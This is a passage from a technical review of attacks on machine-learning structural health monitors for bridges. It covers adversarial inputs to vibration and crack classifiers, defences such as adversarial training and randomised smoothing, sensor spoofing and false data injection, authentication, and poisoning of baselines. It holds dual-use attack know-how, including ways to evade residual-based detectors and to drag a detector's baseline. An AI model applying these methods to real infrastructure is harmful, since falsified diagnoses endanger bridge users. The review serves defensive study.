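$J_{\text{label}}$ is low when the classifier outputs the attacker's target label, which was "normal condition" for every damaged example and the most severe damage for every undamaged one. $J_{\text{change}}$ is the mean squared difference between the original and altered FRFs, and $\lambda$, here set to 1, is its weight.

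When the attack was applied to examples that neither network had been trained on, the classifier labeled all but one of roughly 240 damaged examples (99.58%) as healthy and 100% of the healthy ones as damaged. The attack is therefore universal, meaning that the altering network, once trained, works on each new FRF.

Champneys and colleagues judged by eye whether the altered FRFs still looked like the originals. The false positives were almost indistinguishable from them. The false negatives kept the overall shape of the curve, but their variance, roughly how jagged the curve is, had visibly changed. An engineer who compared the curves would therefore have a better chance of noticing the false negatives, which are the more dangerous errors. In this structure, damage shows up mainly as extra variance at the higher frequencies, so the attack may have worked partly by removing real evidence of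 damage rather than only by exploiting a quirk of the classifier.

In the black-box version, the attacker had training examples and their labels but no gradients. Champneys and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each FRF into ten numbers, then searched for a transformation of these numbers that would reverse the diagnosis. In each of ten runs, the search combined and altered the best of 100 candidates for 100 rounds. It reversed nearly every label, but the altered FRFs looked more like the false class than the true one, and an engineer would probably not have been deceived.

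That search tried about 100,000 candidates and needed at least one query for each, so it would be practical only with direct access to the software. Altering one example at a time produced more convincing frequency response functions (FRFs), with no obvious change in natural frequencies or damping. Champneys and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the examples they show, but argue that an attacker could do the same. Their argument is fair as long as nobody limits or notices the queries.

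Both versions alter FRFs that software has already calculated. An intruder with access to that software could insert the altered values directly. Someone tampering with the sensors would have to produce signals that gave the altered FRFs after filtering and averaging. That is harder, and the experiment doesn't test it.

The network is also shallow, so the result shows that a model needn't be deep to be vulnerable, but it doesn't by itself show that a deep network would fail in the same way. Champneys and colleagues cite earlier successful attacks on support vector machines and decision trees, two older kinds of machine learning, so an owner can't assume that a simpler method is safe.

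### A deep network on a model bridge

Yang and colleagues tested a deep network on a 1:20 scale model of a three-span concrete bridge. They pressed on the deck to crack it and studied four states: no damage, one crack, two cracks and two larger cracks. In each state, they towed a 0.3 kg model car across the deck in 15 seconds while 18 accelerometers recorded the vibration 8,192 times a second. The network correctly identified the state for 99.51% of 270,000 short samples.

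Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 lowered the accuracy to 94.03%, whereas a BIM attack with a budget of 0.003 lowered it to 26.75%. The comparison slightly favours the noise, since about a third of random values exceed one standard deviation, while the attack could never exceed its budget. The single-step attack was weaker and left the accuracy at 38.14%. Even with a budget of 0.001, BIM reduced the accuracy to 57.42%.

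They repeated the test on the Los Alamos data with their own shallow network. Accuracy was 99.60% on the original data and 98.94% with random noise of size 0.1, but it fell to 6.53% under a BIM attack of the same size. With random noise ten times as large, accuracy was still 84.76%. This fits the linear example, in which an attacker with 1,640 inputs has about 40 times the effect of random noise.

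These figures measure accuracy over all the states, so they include errors other than missed damage. A network that mistakes two cracks for one is wrong but still reports damage. On the Los Alamos data, confusing two undamaged states also counts as an error. Yang and colleagues show an example in which their most damaged bridge state is classified as undamaged, but the accuracy of 26.75% doesn't measure how often that happened.

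#### How the data split affects the results

Yang and colleagues used 70% of the data for training and 30% for validation, with no separate test set, and they report accuracy on the entire dataset. Including the training data can't have inflated that figure much, because even if every error had been in the validation data, accuracy there would still have been about 98.4%.

The similarity between the training and validation data is a bigger concern. The paper describes each sample as 20 readings from each of the 18 sensors, which would make 360 numbers, not the 320 it states. Twenty readings at that sampling rate cover 2.4 milliseconds. If the samples don't overlap, one crossing of the car yields 6,144 of them, and the whole dataset equals about 44 crossings. Unless each crossing was assigned entirely to training or to validation, the network was validated on samples recorded immediately before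 or after those it had trained on.

It is also unclear what the network learned from such short samples. A vibration slower than about 410 Hz doesn't complete one cycle in 2.4 milliseconds, so the network can't have been measuring low natural frequencies the way an engineer would. It may have learned how cracks change the pattern of movement across the sensors, or an incidental difference between the recordings made in each state, such as a slight change in the set-up, or both.

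The finding that the network is vulnerable still holds, because the attack succeeded on data much like the training data, where the network should have performed best. The split matters more for the defences, which could appear more effective in this test than they would be on a new crossing or another bridge.

### Training networks to resist attacks

Yang and colleagues compared four existing defences with one of their own. Three of the five are forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data with their correct labels. They express it as

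$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{\tilde{x}_i\in U_i}L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $U_i$ contains the permitted alterations of example $i$. The inner part looks for the most harmful alteration, and the outer part adjusts the weights to withstand it. Finding the truly worst alteration is impractical for a network, so the training software uses an attack as an approximation. Fast adversarial training uses a single-step attack. PGD adversarial training uses an iterative one, with 20 steps in this case, and needs much more computing. Either way, the network learns to resist attacks of roughly the kind and size used in its training.

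Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input with different random noise added and takes the most common answer. It can guarantee that small changes won't alter this answer. In its standard form, if a share $p$ of the noisy copies receive the same answer, the guarantee covers any change smaller than

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, about 2.33 for 99%. The size of a change here means the square root of the sum of its squares over all readings. With the noise level of 0.003 that Yang and colleagues used for the bridge, 99% agreement would give a guarantee of about 0.007. An attack that moves 320 readings by 0.003 each has a size of about 0.054, nearly eight times as large. The guarantee would be sound and still not cover the attack. More noise would extend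 it, but could also drown the signs of damage.

Distillation trains a second network on the probabilities from a first, rather than on plain labels. This tends to make the second network's output change more gradually as its input changes, so an attacker learns less from the gradient. But hiding the gradient doesn't necessarily make the network's decisions more robust. Champneys and colleagues noted that other researchers had broken distillation with attacks designed for that purpose.

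The defence that Yang and colleagues propose combines adversarial training on three kinds of attack with a "circle loss". Just before its final answer, a network represents each input as a list of internal features. The circle loss draws examples of the same state together in this feature space and pushes different states apart, so that a small change is less likely to carry an example across the boundary. It adjusts most strongly the pairs that are furthest from where they should be. The total loss is

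$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CE}}\big(F(x'),y\big)+\beta\,L_{\text{circle}}\big(\phi(x')\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ penalises wrong answers, $\phi(x')$ stands for the features of the adversarial input and $\beta$ sets the weight of the circle loss.

The table gives each network's accuracy in percent when the attacker knows its weights. The budget was 0.003 for the bridge and 0.1 for the Los Alamos data.

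| Defence | Bridge, no attack | Bridge, BIM | Bridge, Carlini–Wagner | Los Alamos, no attack | Los Alamos, BIM | Los Alamos, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.51 | 26.75 | 1.19 | 99.60 | 6.53 | 0.00 |
| Randomised smoothing | 97.94 | 29.23 | 17.15 | 99.51 | 29.31 | 0.00 |
| Distillation | 98.93 | 33.94 | 1.02 | 98.29 | 33.65 | 38.94 |
| Fast adversarial training | 98.86 | 79.24 | 9.76 | 97.59 | 63.00 | 16.88 |
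| PGD adversarial training | 94.81 | 80.30 | 25.19 | 98.47 | 69.47 | 25.24 |
| Mixed attacks with circle loss | 96.98 | 81.08 | 25.22 | 95.88 | 76.47 | 55.47 |

Adversarial training greatly improves robustness to BIM, while smoothing and distillation improve it only slightly. None of the defences is effective against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the bridge data. The best keeps an accuracy of 25.22%, even though one in five of the adversarial inputs used to train it came from that attack.

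The circle loss seems to contribute modestly on the bridge. When Yang and colleagues trained on the same mixture of attacks, the network reached 78.29% against BIM without the circle loss and 81.08% with it. Applying the loss one layer later gave 77.78%, slightly worse than leaving it out. The gain against the Carlini–Wagner attack on the Los Alamos data is much larger, from 25.24% with PGD adversarial training to 55.47% with the mixture and circle loss. But the PGD-trained network was not trained on Carlini–Wagner attacks, so the mixture may account for some of the improvement.

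A defence against one attack can also make another more effective. The AdvGAN attack reduced accuracy to 71.31% on the undefended bridge network, but to 65.64% on the network with fast adversarial training.

#### The cost, and a benefit without an attacker

The mixed defence raises the error rate on unaltered bridge data from 0.49% to 3.02%. At one sample an hour, that would mean about five wrong classifications a week instead of about one. Some would only confuse one kind of damage with another, but an operator who has never seen an attack may still decide that the protection does not justify the extra errors.

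The defended network does handle ordinary noise better, which is useful even if no one attacks. With random noise of size 0.005, it reached 97.28%, against 80.54% for the undefended network. At 0.007, the figures were 86.00% and 69.53%.

#### Keeping the weights private

Yang and colleagues also transferred adversarial inputs from a substitute network, as a black-box attacker would. The undefended bridge network was still 75.46% accurate against BIM and 93.74% accurate against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had been much more damaging with full access. Restricting access to the weights is therefore worth doing, although it helped less on the Los Alamos data, where transferred BIM inputs still reduced accuracy to 44.82%. When the mixed defence was added, accuracy against transferred BIM inputs was 93.98% for the bridge network and 81.88% for the Los Alamos network.

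#### Filtering the input

Filtering the data before it reaches the model might remove an attack, but a filter strong enough to do so could also remove the signs of damage. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that, in convolutional networks (a common type of image classifier), an attack's strength lies mainly in the middle and high frequencies of the image, which carry its finer detail. A photograph may still be recognisable after some of that detail is removed. In vibration data, however, the high frequencies may contain the information needed for the diagnosis, as they do on the Los Alamos structure. Yang and colleagues consider many of the filters developed for images unsuitable for monitoring data.

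#### Attackers who know the defence

Yang and colleagues ran the same four attacks against every defence, but a real attacker might design one for the defence in use. *TaFD* (2026) describes such a test of an image defence that first identifies the type of attack. When the attacker also tried to mislead this first stage, its accuracy fell by amounts that varied widely between attacks. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

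### From laboratory classifiers to working monitors

Adversarial inputs have also caused errors in models that assess the health of machines. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, used the single-step method against a system that determines when equipment needs maintenance. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) tested several attacks on machine vibration signals and described such attacks as little studied at the time. These results make it less likely that the Los Alamos results are peculiar to one dataset, but a rotating machine produces a far more regular signal than a bridge in wind and traffic.

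Lan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human threats in AI-driven asset management systems*, present attacks and defences for a deep-learning bridge monitor that uses vibrations from passing traffic. They consider both false positives and false negatives. In *SHM* (2026), the French research institute CEA-List reports an experimental attack on a structural monitoring system, but the attack used a backdoor, not an adversarial input.

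Champneys et al. and Yang et al. both attacked supervised classifiers, which had learned from labelled examples of damage. Many bridges have no such examples, and Champneys et al. expect this to limit the use of adversarial training. That training uses altered recordings of damage, so an owner needs original recordings to alter.

A novelty detector doesn't need labels, but it may be open to the same kind of attack. Zhou and colleagues adapt the attack to models that produce a number instead of a class, in this case a prediction of how long an engine will last, which an attacker can push up or down. The damage score of Jian and colleagues' autoencoder is also a number, so an attacker seeking a false negative would look for the small change that lowers it most. The laboratory results on classifiers don't indicate how large that change would have to be.

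Zhou and colleagues also propose a defence that might suit a novelty detector. It randomly deletes some of the inputs, fills the gaps with an autoencoder and makes a prediction, then repeats this many times. Inputs from the same part of the engine get different chances of deletion, because an attacker is likely to push them in the same direction. On simulated engine data, the researchers found this combination more robust than a conventional deep network. On a bridge, neighbouring accelerometers would be the obvious group to give different chances of deletion.

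Weather could make an attack easier on a real bridge. In Kamali and colleagues' simulated truss, seasonal changes masked moderate damage even without an attacker. Slightly worse damage would score just above the threshold, and a very small alteration could hide it.

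## False signals at the sensor and the camera

The attacks on the Los Alamos frame and the model bridge altered numbers that were already inside a computer. On a working bridge, an attacker could introduce false values in several ways. False data injection changes readings in transit or in storage. Sensor spoofing makes the sensor report a false value. An attacker could also physically alter the structure or scene that the sensor measures.

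Researchers often do not distinguish between these methods. Zambrano and colleagues count any false value as false data injection, even a false command to a damper, and *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (2019) includes compromised sensors under the same term. The differences matter to an owner because each method requires different access and leaves different evidence.

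| Method | What the attacker needs | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Access to the network, software or files, and the secret key if the readings are authenticated | Unusual message timing, access logs, files that no longer match their backups |
| Sensor spoofing | A position near the sensor or its cables, and usually knowledge of that type of sensor | Disagreement with other sensors, or a broken seal if someone swapped the device; network logs may look normal |
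| Physical change | Access to the site, and enough time and material | The change itself, until someone removes it |

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* describes tampering with physical sensors as tedious and data links as an easier target. The toll bridge in the earlier example fits this view, since a vandal on the riverbank can reach only a few of its sixteen accelerometers, while a stolen cloud password gives access to all of them. The paper studies aircraft maintenance forecasts with 3 of 21 sensors under attack, and it raises the objection that somebody with such access would attack the aircraft's navigation instead. This objection is weaker for a bridge monitor, which usually controls nothing, so its diagnosis is the main target.

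Altering messages in transit can disturb their timing. Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, placed an attacker between a temperature sensor and the system that used its readings. Their detector compares the usual distribution of gaps between messages, $P$, with the current one, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

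$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

$D$ measures how far one distribution departs from another, so it is zero when the timing hasn't changed and grows as the distributions separate. Cash and colleagues tested both the attack and the detector in real experiments. The detector doesn't require the true temperature, but it would miss later edits to the stored readings.

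An attacker who physically changes a bridge can cause a wrong diagnosis even though the sensor readings are correct. In the formula for a single mass on a spring, frequency depends on stiffness divided by mass. To hide a 10% loss of stiffness, the attacker would have to remove 10% of the mass, or 50 tonnes if the moving part of the bridge weighs 500. To fake damage, the attacker could add 10 tonnes, about the weight of a loaded lorry, which would lower the frequency by about 1%. A false positive is therefore easier to cause than a false negative, although anyone who visits the bridge can see a parked lorry.

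### How a sensor can respond to the wrong signal

An attacker can sometimes spoof a sensor without touching it. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of physical attacks on sensors, uses the term "out-of-band vulnerability" for a security weakness that arises because a sensor responds to something it was not built to measure. One type, the out-of-range vulnerability, involves a signal of the intended kind that is too strong or outside the intended frequencies, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound. The other, the cross-field vulnerability, involves a different kind of signal, as when a microphone responds to light.

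Sound can interfere with accelerometers, a weakness called a cross-field vulnerability. Many small accelerometers contain a tiny mass on silicon springs, and a circuit measures how far the mass moves. Like a bridge, the mass has a natural frequency. Sound near that frequency can make the mass swing, so the circuit registers acceleration even when the structure is still.

Later stages of the sensor should remove a false signal, but they do so imperfectly. A filter weakens unwanted frequencies without eliminating them, and an overloaded amplifier can turn a vibration into a constant offset. Sampling too rarely can also make a fast vibration look slow, just as photographing a clock every 61 seconds makes the second hand appear to move only one second between photos.

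Acoustic work on accelerometers dates from 2017, when Trippel and colleagues showed that sound could bias the reported acceleration as well as add noise. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attacker has to know the target sensor's resonant frequency, though studying an identical device can reveal it. They add that researchers have used sound against motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors only from less than eight metres away, often with equipment that is hard to carry or hide. They also warn that published attacks tend to assume favourable conditions.

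Most of Xiao and colleagues' examples come from drones, vehicles and voice-controlled devices, so the evidence for bridges is indirect. Some bridge accelerometers are larger and designed differently, and an owner can't assume either that they share the same out-of-band responses (reactions to signals outside the range a sensor is meant to measure) or that they don't. The data sheet is unlikely to settle the question, because Xiao and colleagues find that manufacturers mostly test whether a sensor measures its intended signal accurately, and that data sheets don't document out-of-band responses. These responses can also cause errors without an attacker. System developers told the researchers that vibration sensors mounted at certain places on a circuit board gave inaccurate readings because of resonance in the wider system.

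### Why a chosen error is harder than a disturbance

Disturbing a sensor is much easier than making a deep network give a chosen wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues say that the relationship between a sensor's signal and a network's output is complex and opaque, and that networks can tolerate limited corruption. To cause a particular error, an attacker usually has to find weaknesses in both the sensor and the model.

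In the linear detector from the previous section, an attacker who could set each of the 1,000 inputs separately had about 32 times the effect of random noise of the same size. An attacker who can only turn one fixed disturbance up or down typically does no better than noise, unless the disturbance's shape happens to match the detector's weights. To have the same effect as the precise attack, the disturbance would have to be about 32 times as strong, and an engineer would be far more likely to notice it.

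A spoofed signal also adds to whatever the bridge is doing at that moment. The attacker doesn't know exactly when the next lorry will arrive or how hard it will shake the deck, so the disturbance has to work for many possible recordings. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks that search for a suitable physical signal with gradient methods, or by trial and error when the model's internals are hidden. Such a search is easier on a device that the attacker owns than on a bridge. (A backdoor lowers the difficulty, because the attacker only has to produce the trigger, which can be an object fixed to a metal plate.)

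A crude disturbance may still cause a false positive, because strong interference differs from the baseline signals that a novelty detector treats as normal. For the same reason, an attacker who tries to mask signs of damage with noise is likely to set off the alarm. Spoofing therefore looks more useful to an extortionist who wants false alarms than to a contractor who wants to hide a bad weld.

### Altered images of cracks

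Image-based inspection faces the same three kinds of attack. An attacker can gain access to a stored photograph and edit it, overwhelm the camera with a strong light, or paint or fill the concrete. Editing the photograph gives by far the most control, because the attacker can set every pixel separately, as the gradient methods require.

In *Attack-inspired Calibration Loss for Calibrating Crack Recognition*, Chen, Chen and colleagues used such a method to calibrate crack classifiers rather than to deceive them. They trained a standard image network on each of three crack datasets (CRACK2019, SDNET2018 and their own BRIDGE2024). For each photograph, they changed the network's internal features in small steps until its answer flipped, and counted the steps. On all three datasets, answers that flipped after fewer steps were less likely to have been correct.

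They use this count to correct the network's confidence, which they found to be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If photograph $i$ needed more steps than photograph $j$, the network should be at least as confident about $i$, and a simple version of the training penalty is

$$L=\max\{0,\ \mathrm{conf}_j-\mathrm{conf}_i\}$$

This proved too strict because it requires the count to be right for every photograph, so Chen and colleagues compare groups of photographs instead. Confidence matters for security where people review only low-confidence images, because a crack that the network confidently classifies as sound concrete never reaches a reviewer. But Chen and colleagues altered features inside the network rather than pixels, so their counts don't indicate how visible a change to the photograph would have to be.

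In *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023) altered photographs of cracks. Their generator network changes an image just enough for a classifier to put it in the opposite class, while the classifier is trained to put the generator's images in a third class, "fake". On the crack dataset, which has 458 photographs, the altered images were meant to explain the classifier's decisions, since subtracting the altered image from the original shows where the crack is.

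For that to work, the generator has to add or remove the crack itself. An engineer might also see sound concrete in the altered picture, so the picture is closer to a forged photograph than to an adversarial input. Bischof and colleagues report that their method made classifiers more resistant to projected gradient descent, but they tested it on photographs of apples with worm damage, so the result doesn't show how well a crack classifier would resist the same attack.

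Some crack-detection papers use the word "adversarial" for ordinary mistakes. *An Adaptive Structural Learning of Deep Belief Network for Image-based Crack Detection* (2021) applies it to unaltered photographs in SDNET2018 that its model misjudged. The paper also reports that the dataset contains some wrongly labelled photographs, which human experts could not judge from the image. Chen and colleagues used the same dataset, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been right.

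#### Models that outline a crack

Segmentation models label every pixel, which lets software measure a crack's length and width. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes such models in general as highly vulnerable to adversarial inputs and says that adversarial training for them remains underexplored, but it does not test cracks. Cracks cover so few pixels that per-pixel accuracy can hide a successful attack. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a crack three pixels wide that runs from top to bottom covers 672 pixels, or 1.3% of the image. If an attack erased that crack from the model's output and changed nothing else, the model would still be 98.7% accurate per pixel. Intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true cracks share divided by the area that either covers, is a better measure because it would fall to zero.

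#### Marks on a real surface

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Bischof and colleagues altered a real surface. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) tested physical objects, but they were traffic signs. Marks that looked like natural damage misled sign classifiers in both digital images and physical tests.

Marks on a road sign are only loosely comparable to marks on concrete. People ignore wear on a sign because it doesn't affect the meaning, but a bridge inspector is looking for wear, so a realistic false crack might deceive the inspector as well as the model. The threat specific to deep learning is a mark that a person would ignore but that makes the model miss a real crack beside it. The mark would have to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and a drone that takes overlapping photographs gives the model several chances to detect the crack.

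### Authenticated readings

Authentication is the most direct defence against false data injection. The sensor and the receiving computer share a secret key $k$. For every reading $y$, the sensor calculates a short tag

$$t=T_k(\text{sensor number},\ \text{counter},\ y)$$

and sends it along. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the reading if the tags differ. Somebody without the key can't work out the right tag for a changed reading. The counter rises with every message, so an old reading sent again also fails.

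The tag shows where a reading came from but does not verify the reading itself, so a spoofed accelerometer will attach a valid tag to a false acceleration. Zambrano and colleagues also note that an attacker who has a sensor's key can fake its data. If a plain cable carries the signal to a recorder and the recorder adds the tag, the signal is unprotected on the cable. The tag also cannot detect changes made after it is checked. Champneys and colleagues altered frequency response functions that software had already calculated, and tags on the raw readings would not have prevented this. However, an auditor with the authenticated recordings could recalculate the functions and find the difference.

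### Sensors that should agree

Comparing sensors can reveal a spoofed one, particularly if they work differently. Xiao and colleagues consider it hard to attack several sensors at once, since even sensors of the same kind often have different resonances. They suggest building several sensing elements with different resonances into one accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working. Redundancy doesn't help against interference that reaches every sensor through a shared power supply.

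Combining sensors can also concentrate the risk in one of them. Software usually gives more weight to precise instruments, often in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the typical error. If one instrument has an error of 1 and another an error of 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and spoofing the precise one moves the combined value almost as far as spoofing both. Xiao and colleagues cite attacks on navigation systems that exploited a dominant sensor in this way.

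*Sensor fault management techniques for wireless smart sensor networks* (2019) describes an automatic method that detects faulty channels, identifies the type of fault with a neural network, and corrects the data or replaces it with estimates. On field measurements from a bridge, the method improved estimates of the bridge's dynamic properties. If an attack caused the fault, though, replacing the data hides evidence, so the operator should keep the original readings.

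#### A beam with three sensors

A bridge monitor can check for false signals without labelled examples of attacks, by testing whether the sensors' readings are physically consistent with one another. In control systems, software can partly predict each reading from the commands it has just given, but a bridge monitor gives no commands, and usually nobody measures the force of the traffic.

Take a uniform beam of length $L$ that rests on a support at each end, with accelerometers at the quarter point, midspan and three-quarter point. At its lowest natural frequency, the beam moves in the mode shape

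$$\phi(x)=\sin\left(\frac{\pi x}{L}\right)$$

so the three sensors should show amplitudes in the proportions 0.71, 1 and 0.71, however hard the traffic shakes the beam.

| Readings | Quarter point | Midspan | Three-quarter point | Midspan divided by quarter point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Midspan reduced by 20% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| All reduced by 20% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1.41 |

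When an attacker reduces only the midspan reading, the two outer sensors still agree, but the midspan ratio is wrong. An engineer would suspect the midspan sensor, provided nobody has altered the outer pair together. A wrong calibration factor would look the same, so the check identifies a bad channel but not the cause.

The choice of comparison matters. Engineers often compare mode shapes with the modal assurance criterion, which is 1 for identical shapes:

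$$\frac{(\boldsymbol\phi\cdot\boldsymbol\psi)^2}{(\boldsymbol\phi\cdot\boldsymbol\phi)(\boldsymbol\psi\cdot\boldsymbol\psi)}$$

For the genuine and altered shapes it is 0.988, which suggests near-perfect agreement even though one reading is off by a fifth. The plain ratio shows the change much more clearly. Because real damage can also change a mode shape, the tolerance must allow some deviation, and a careful attacker can stay within it.

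A numerical model of the bridge allows a broader check. Let $\mathbf z$ be the differences between the readings and the model's predictions, and let $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ be their covariance under normal conditions. The usual test raises an alarm when $\mathbf z^{\top}\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf z$ is too large. This score is calculated the same way as the damage score described earlier. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an attack that evades this test by replacing $\mathbf z$ with a linear transformation of it plus random noise. The simplest example reverses every sign in $\mathbf z$. The score doesn't change, because the minus signs cancel, but the software corrects its estimate in the wrong direction.

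An existing detector catches such attacks by comparing the suspect sensors with a few that are known to be safe. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* calls the assumption of known-safe sensors restrictive and seeks a method that does not need it, but still assumes a limit on how many sensors the attacker can control at once. Having a known-safe sensor may be practical on a bridge, where the owner could install one instrument with its own battery and recorder, off the network, and have somebody collect the data by hand.

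Without such a reference, an attacker who controls all three channels can defeat the comparison. Reducing every reading by 20% keeps the ratio at 1.41 and looks like lighter traffic. Replaying an old recording from all three sensors is worse, because it contains the undamaged beam's natural frequencies and the correct mode shape. The counter in an authenticated message would expose a replay on the network, but not one by someone who holds the keys. A mismatch with the day's temperature or with a train that crossed at a known time might also expose the replay.

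The owner can also create an event that the attacker doesn't expect. If a lorry of known weight $P$ stops at midspan, the beam sinks there by

$$\delta=\frac{PL^3}{48EI}$$

where $EI$ is its bending stiffness. A uniform 10% loss of stiffness increases the deflection by 11%. A surveyor can measure it with an instrument that has no connection to the monitoring system. A small local crack might change it too little to measure, but an old recording wouldn't show the lorry at all.

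## Data poisoning: corrupting what the model learns as normal

Data poisoning is the corruption of training or baseline data. It can do harm for longer than a replayed recording, which deceives a monitor only during the replay, because a model built on corrupted data continues to misclassify genuine readings. These may include readings from a crack that appears after the attacker has gone.

Some attackers want general degradation, with as many errors of any kind as possible. Others want a targeted error, such as a model that misses damage at one joint. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, calls general degradation "indiscriminate" and treats backdoor poisoning, which relies on a trigger, as a separate category. An operator has a fair chance of noticing general degradation because the model does badly on ordinary test data, but a targeted error can leave nearly all the test results unchanged.

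An attacker who can edit the labels may mark cracked examples as sound without changing the recordings, while one who can edit the recordings may alter them and leave the correct labels in place. Bai, Xing and colleagues list these as corrupted-label and clean-label attacks in *Backdoor Attack and Defense on Deep Learning*. An engineer could find corrupted labels by comparing them with inspection reports, but clean-label examples pass that check because their labels are correct.

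### Forty-eight wrong labels

Wrong labels do the most damage in a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a network to recognise vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. He relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which changed 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the trucks used for training. On average over three training runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

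Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on a rare class, as with the noisy hours on the rail bridge. An attack that affects only one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the test data. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the problem, provided the attacker couldn't also change the test labels.

Dahme's figures call for some caution. If the clean network had recognised most trucks, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet he reports no loss. Either the clean network already confused trucks with something other than cars, or the poisoned network gained accuracy on other classes. His largest test also relabels 192 trucks, although he says the training set contains about 182. The argument about rare classes holds without these results, but the claim that 48 labels are enough rests on one small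 network and one dataset.

### Baselines that were wrong from the start

Training data can be wrong without an attacker. Xu, Zou and Okatani (2023), in *How Do Label Errors Affect Thin Crack Detection by DNNs*, added artificial labelling errors to measure the effect on crack detectors. They point out that people make mistakes when labelling thin cracks because the cracks are hard to identify in images. In vibration monitoring, the usual worry is that the structure was already damaged when the baseline was recorded. Kamali and colleagues assume the structure is healthy when they collect their baseline, and a detector cannot check that assumption from the baseline alone.

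Suppose that a sound bridge has a natural frequency of 2.00 Hz, with readings that scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz. An alarm three standard deviations below the mean sounds at 1.97 Hz. A crack that lowers the frequency to 1.96 Hz would set it off. Now suppose that the crack opened nine months into a twelve-month baseline. The mean falls to 1.99 Hz and the standard deviation doubles:

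$$\sqrt{0.01^2+0.25\times 0.75\times 0.04^2}=0.02$$

The alarm threshold is now 1.93 Hz, so the system classifies the cracked bridge as normal. The three months of corrupted data shifted the threshold mostly by widening the scatter rather than by moving the mean.

Deliberate poisoning and honest mistakes can produce identical data, even though an attacker picks the examples that matter most and mistakes are untargeted. For example, an owner who deliberately records the baseline after a crack has opened produces the same file as an owner who doesn't know about the crack. An independent inspection when recording begins could find the crack in either case.

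### Why novelty detectors are a special case

A novelty detector often has only baseline recordings to learn from, and the software calculates both the centre of normal behaviour and the alarm threshold from them. An attacker who alters the baseline can therefore change what triggers the alarm. The attacker does not need to falsify labels, because the software treats every baseline recording as normal. The owner often also lacks the known examples of damage that could be used to test a supervised classifier.

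As early as 2009, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues warned in *Antidote* that adversaries could manipulate the data from which a detector learns normal behaviour. They tested attacks and a defence on a detector of unusual network traffic. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* lists only simple anomaly detectors as earlier targets of poisoning research.

Retraining increases the risk. If a detector updates its baseline from new readings, anyone who can send it readings can influence that baseline, even without access to the stored data. The usual safeguard is to learn only from readings that raised no alarm. This keeps a sudden change out of the baseline, but a change slow enough to avoid raising an alarm can still get in.

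### How far accepted data can drag the baseline

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates the limits of such an attack for a simple detector. The detector averages $n$ past samples to find a centre and raises an alarm when a new sample is further than a fixed radius $r$ from that centre. The attacker knows the detector and can add samples but can't change old ones.

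The attacker's best move is to place each false sample at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the change to be hidden. If the detector keeps a fixed number of samples and drops an old one whenever a new one arrives, each false sample moves the centre by $r/n$. After $i$ false samples, the centre has moved a distance, measured in radii, of

$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

Kloft and Laskov prove this for windows that drop an average sample, show that it holds on average when the dropped sample is random, and argue that dropping the oldest is no safer. If the detector keeps everything, each new sample counts for less than the one before:

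$$D_i\le\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+i}\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Other researchers had found in 2006 that the attacker's effort grows exponentially when the detector keeps all its data. The result for a fixed window was new, and it implies much weaker protection against poisoning.

For a bridge with one sample an hour and a one-year baseline, $n$ is 8,760. Moving the centre by one radius, enough to hide damage two radii from the original centre, takes one year if the detector uses a sliding window and at least 1.7 years if it keeps all past samples. Moving it by three radii takes three years and at least 19 years, respectively. Keeping all samples is safer, but the detector then adapts slowly to legitimate changes.

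These figures assume that every new sample is false. If the attacker controls only a share $\nu$ of them, the genuine samples keep pulling the centre back. The two effects balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so on average the shift can never exceed

$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who can falsify one of the 24 readings taken each day could move the centre by at most 1/23 of a radius, or about 4%, however long the attack lasted. To move it by a whole radius, the attacker would need to falsify half of all readings.

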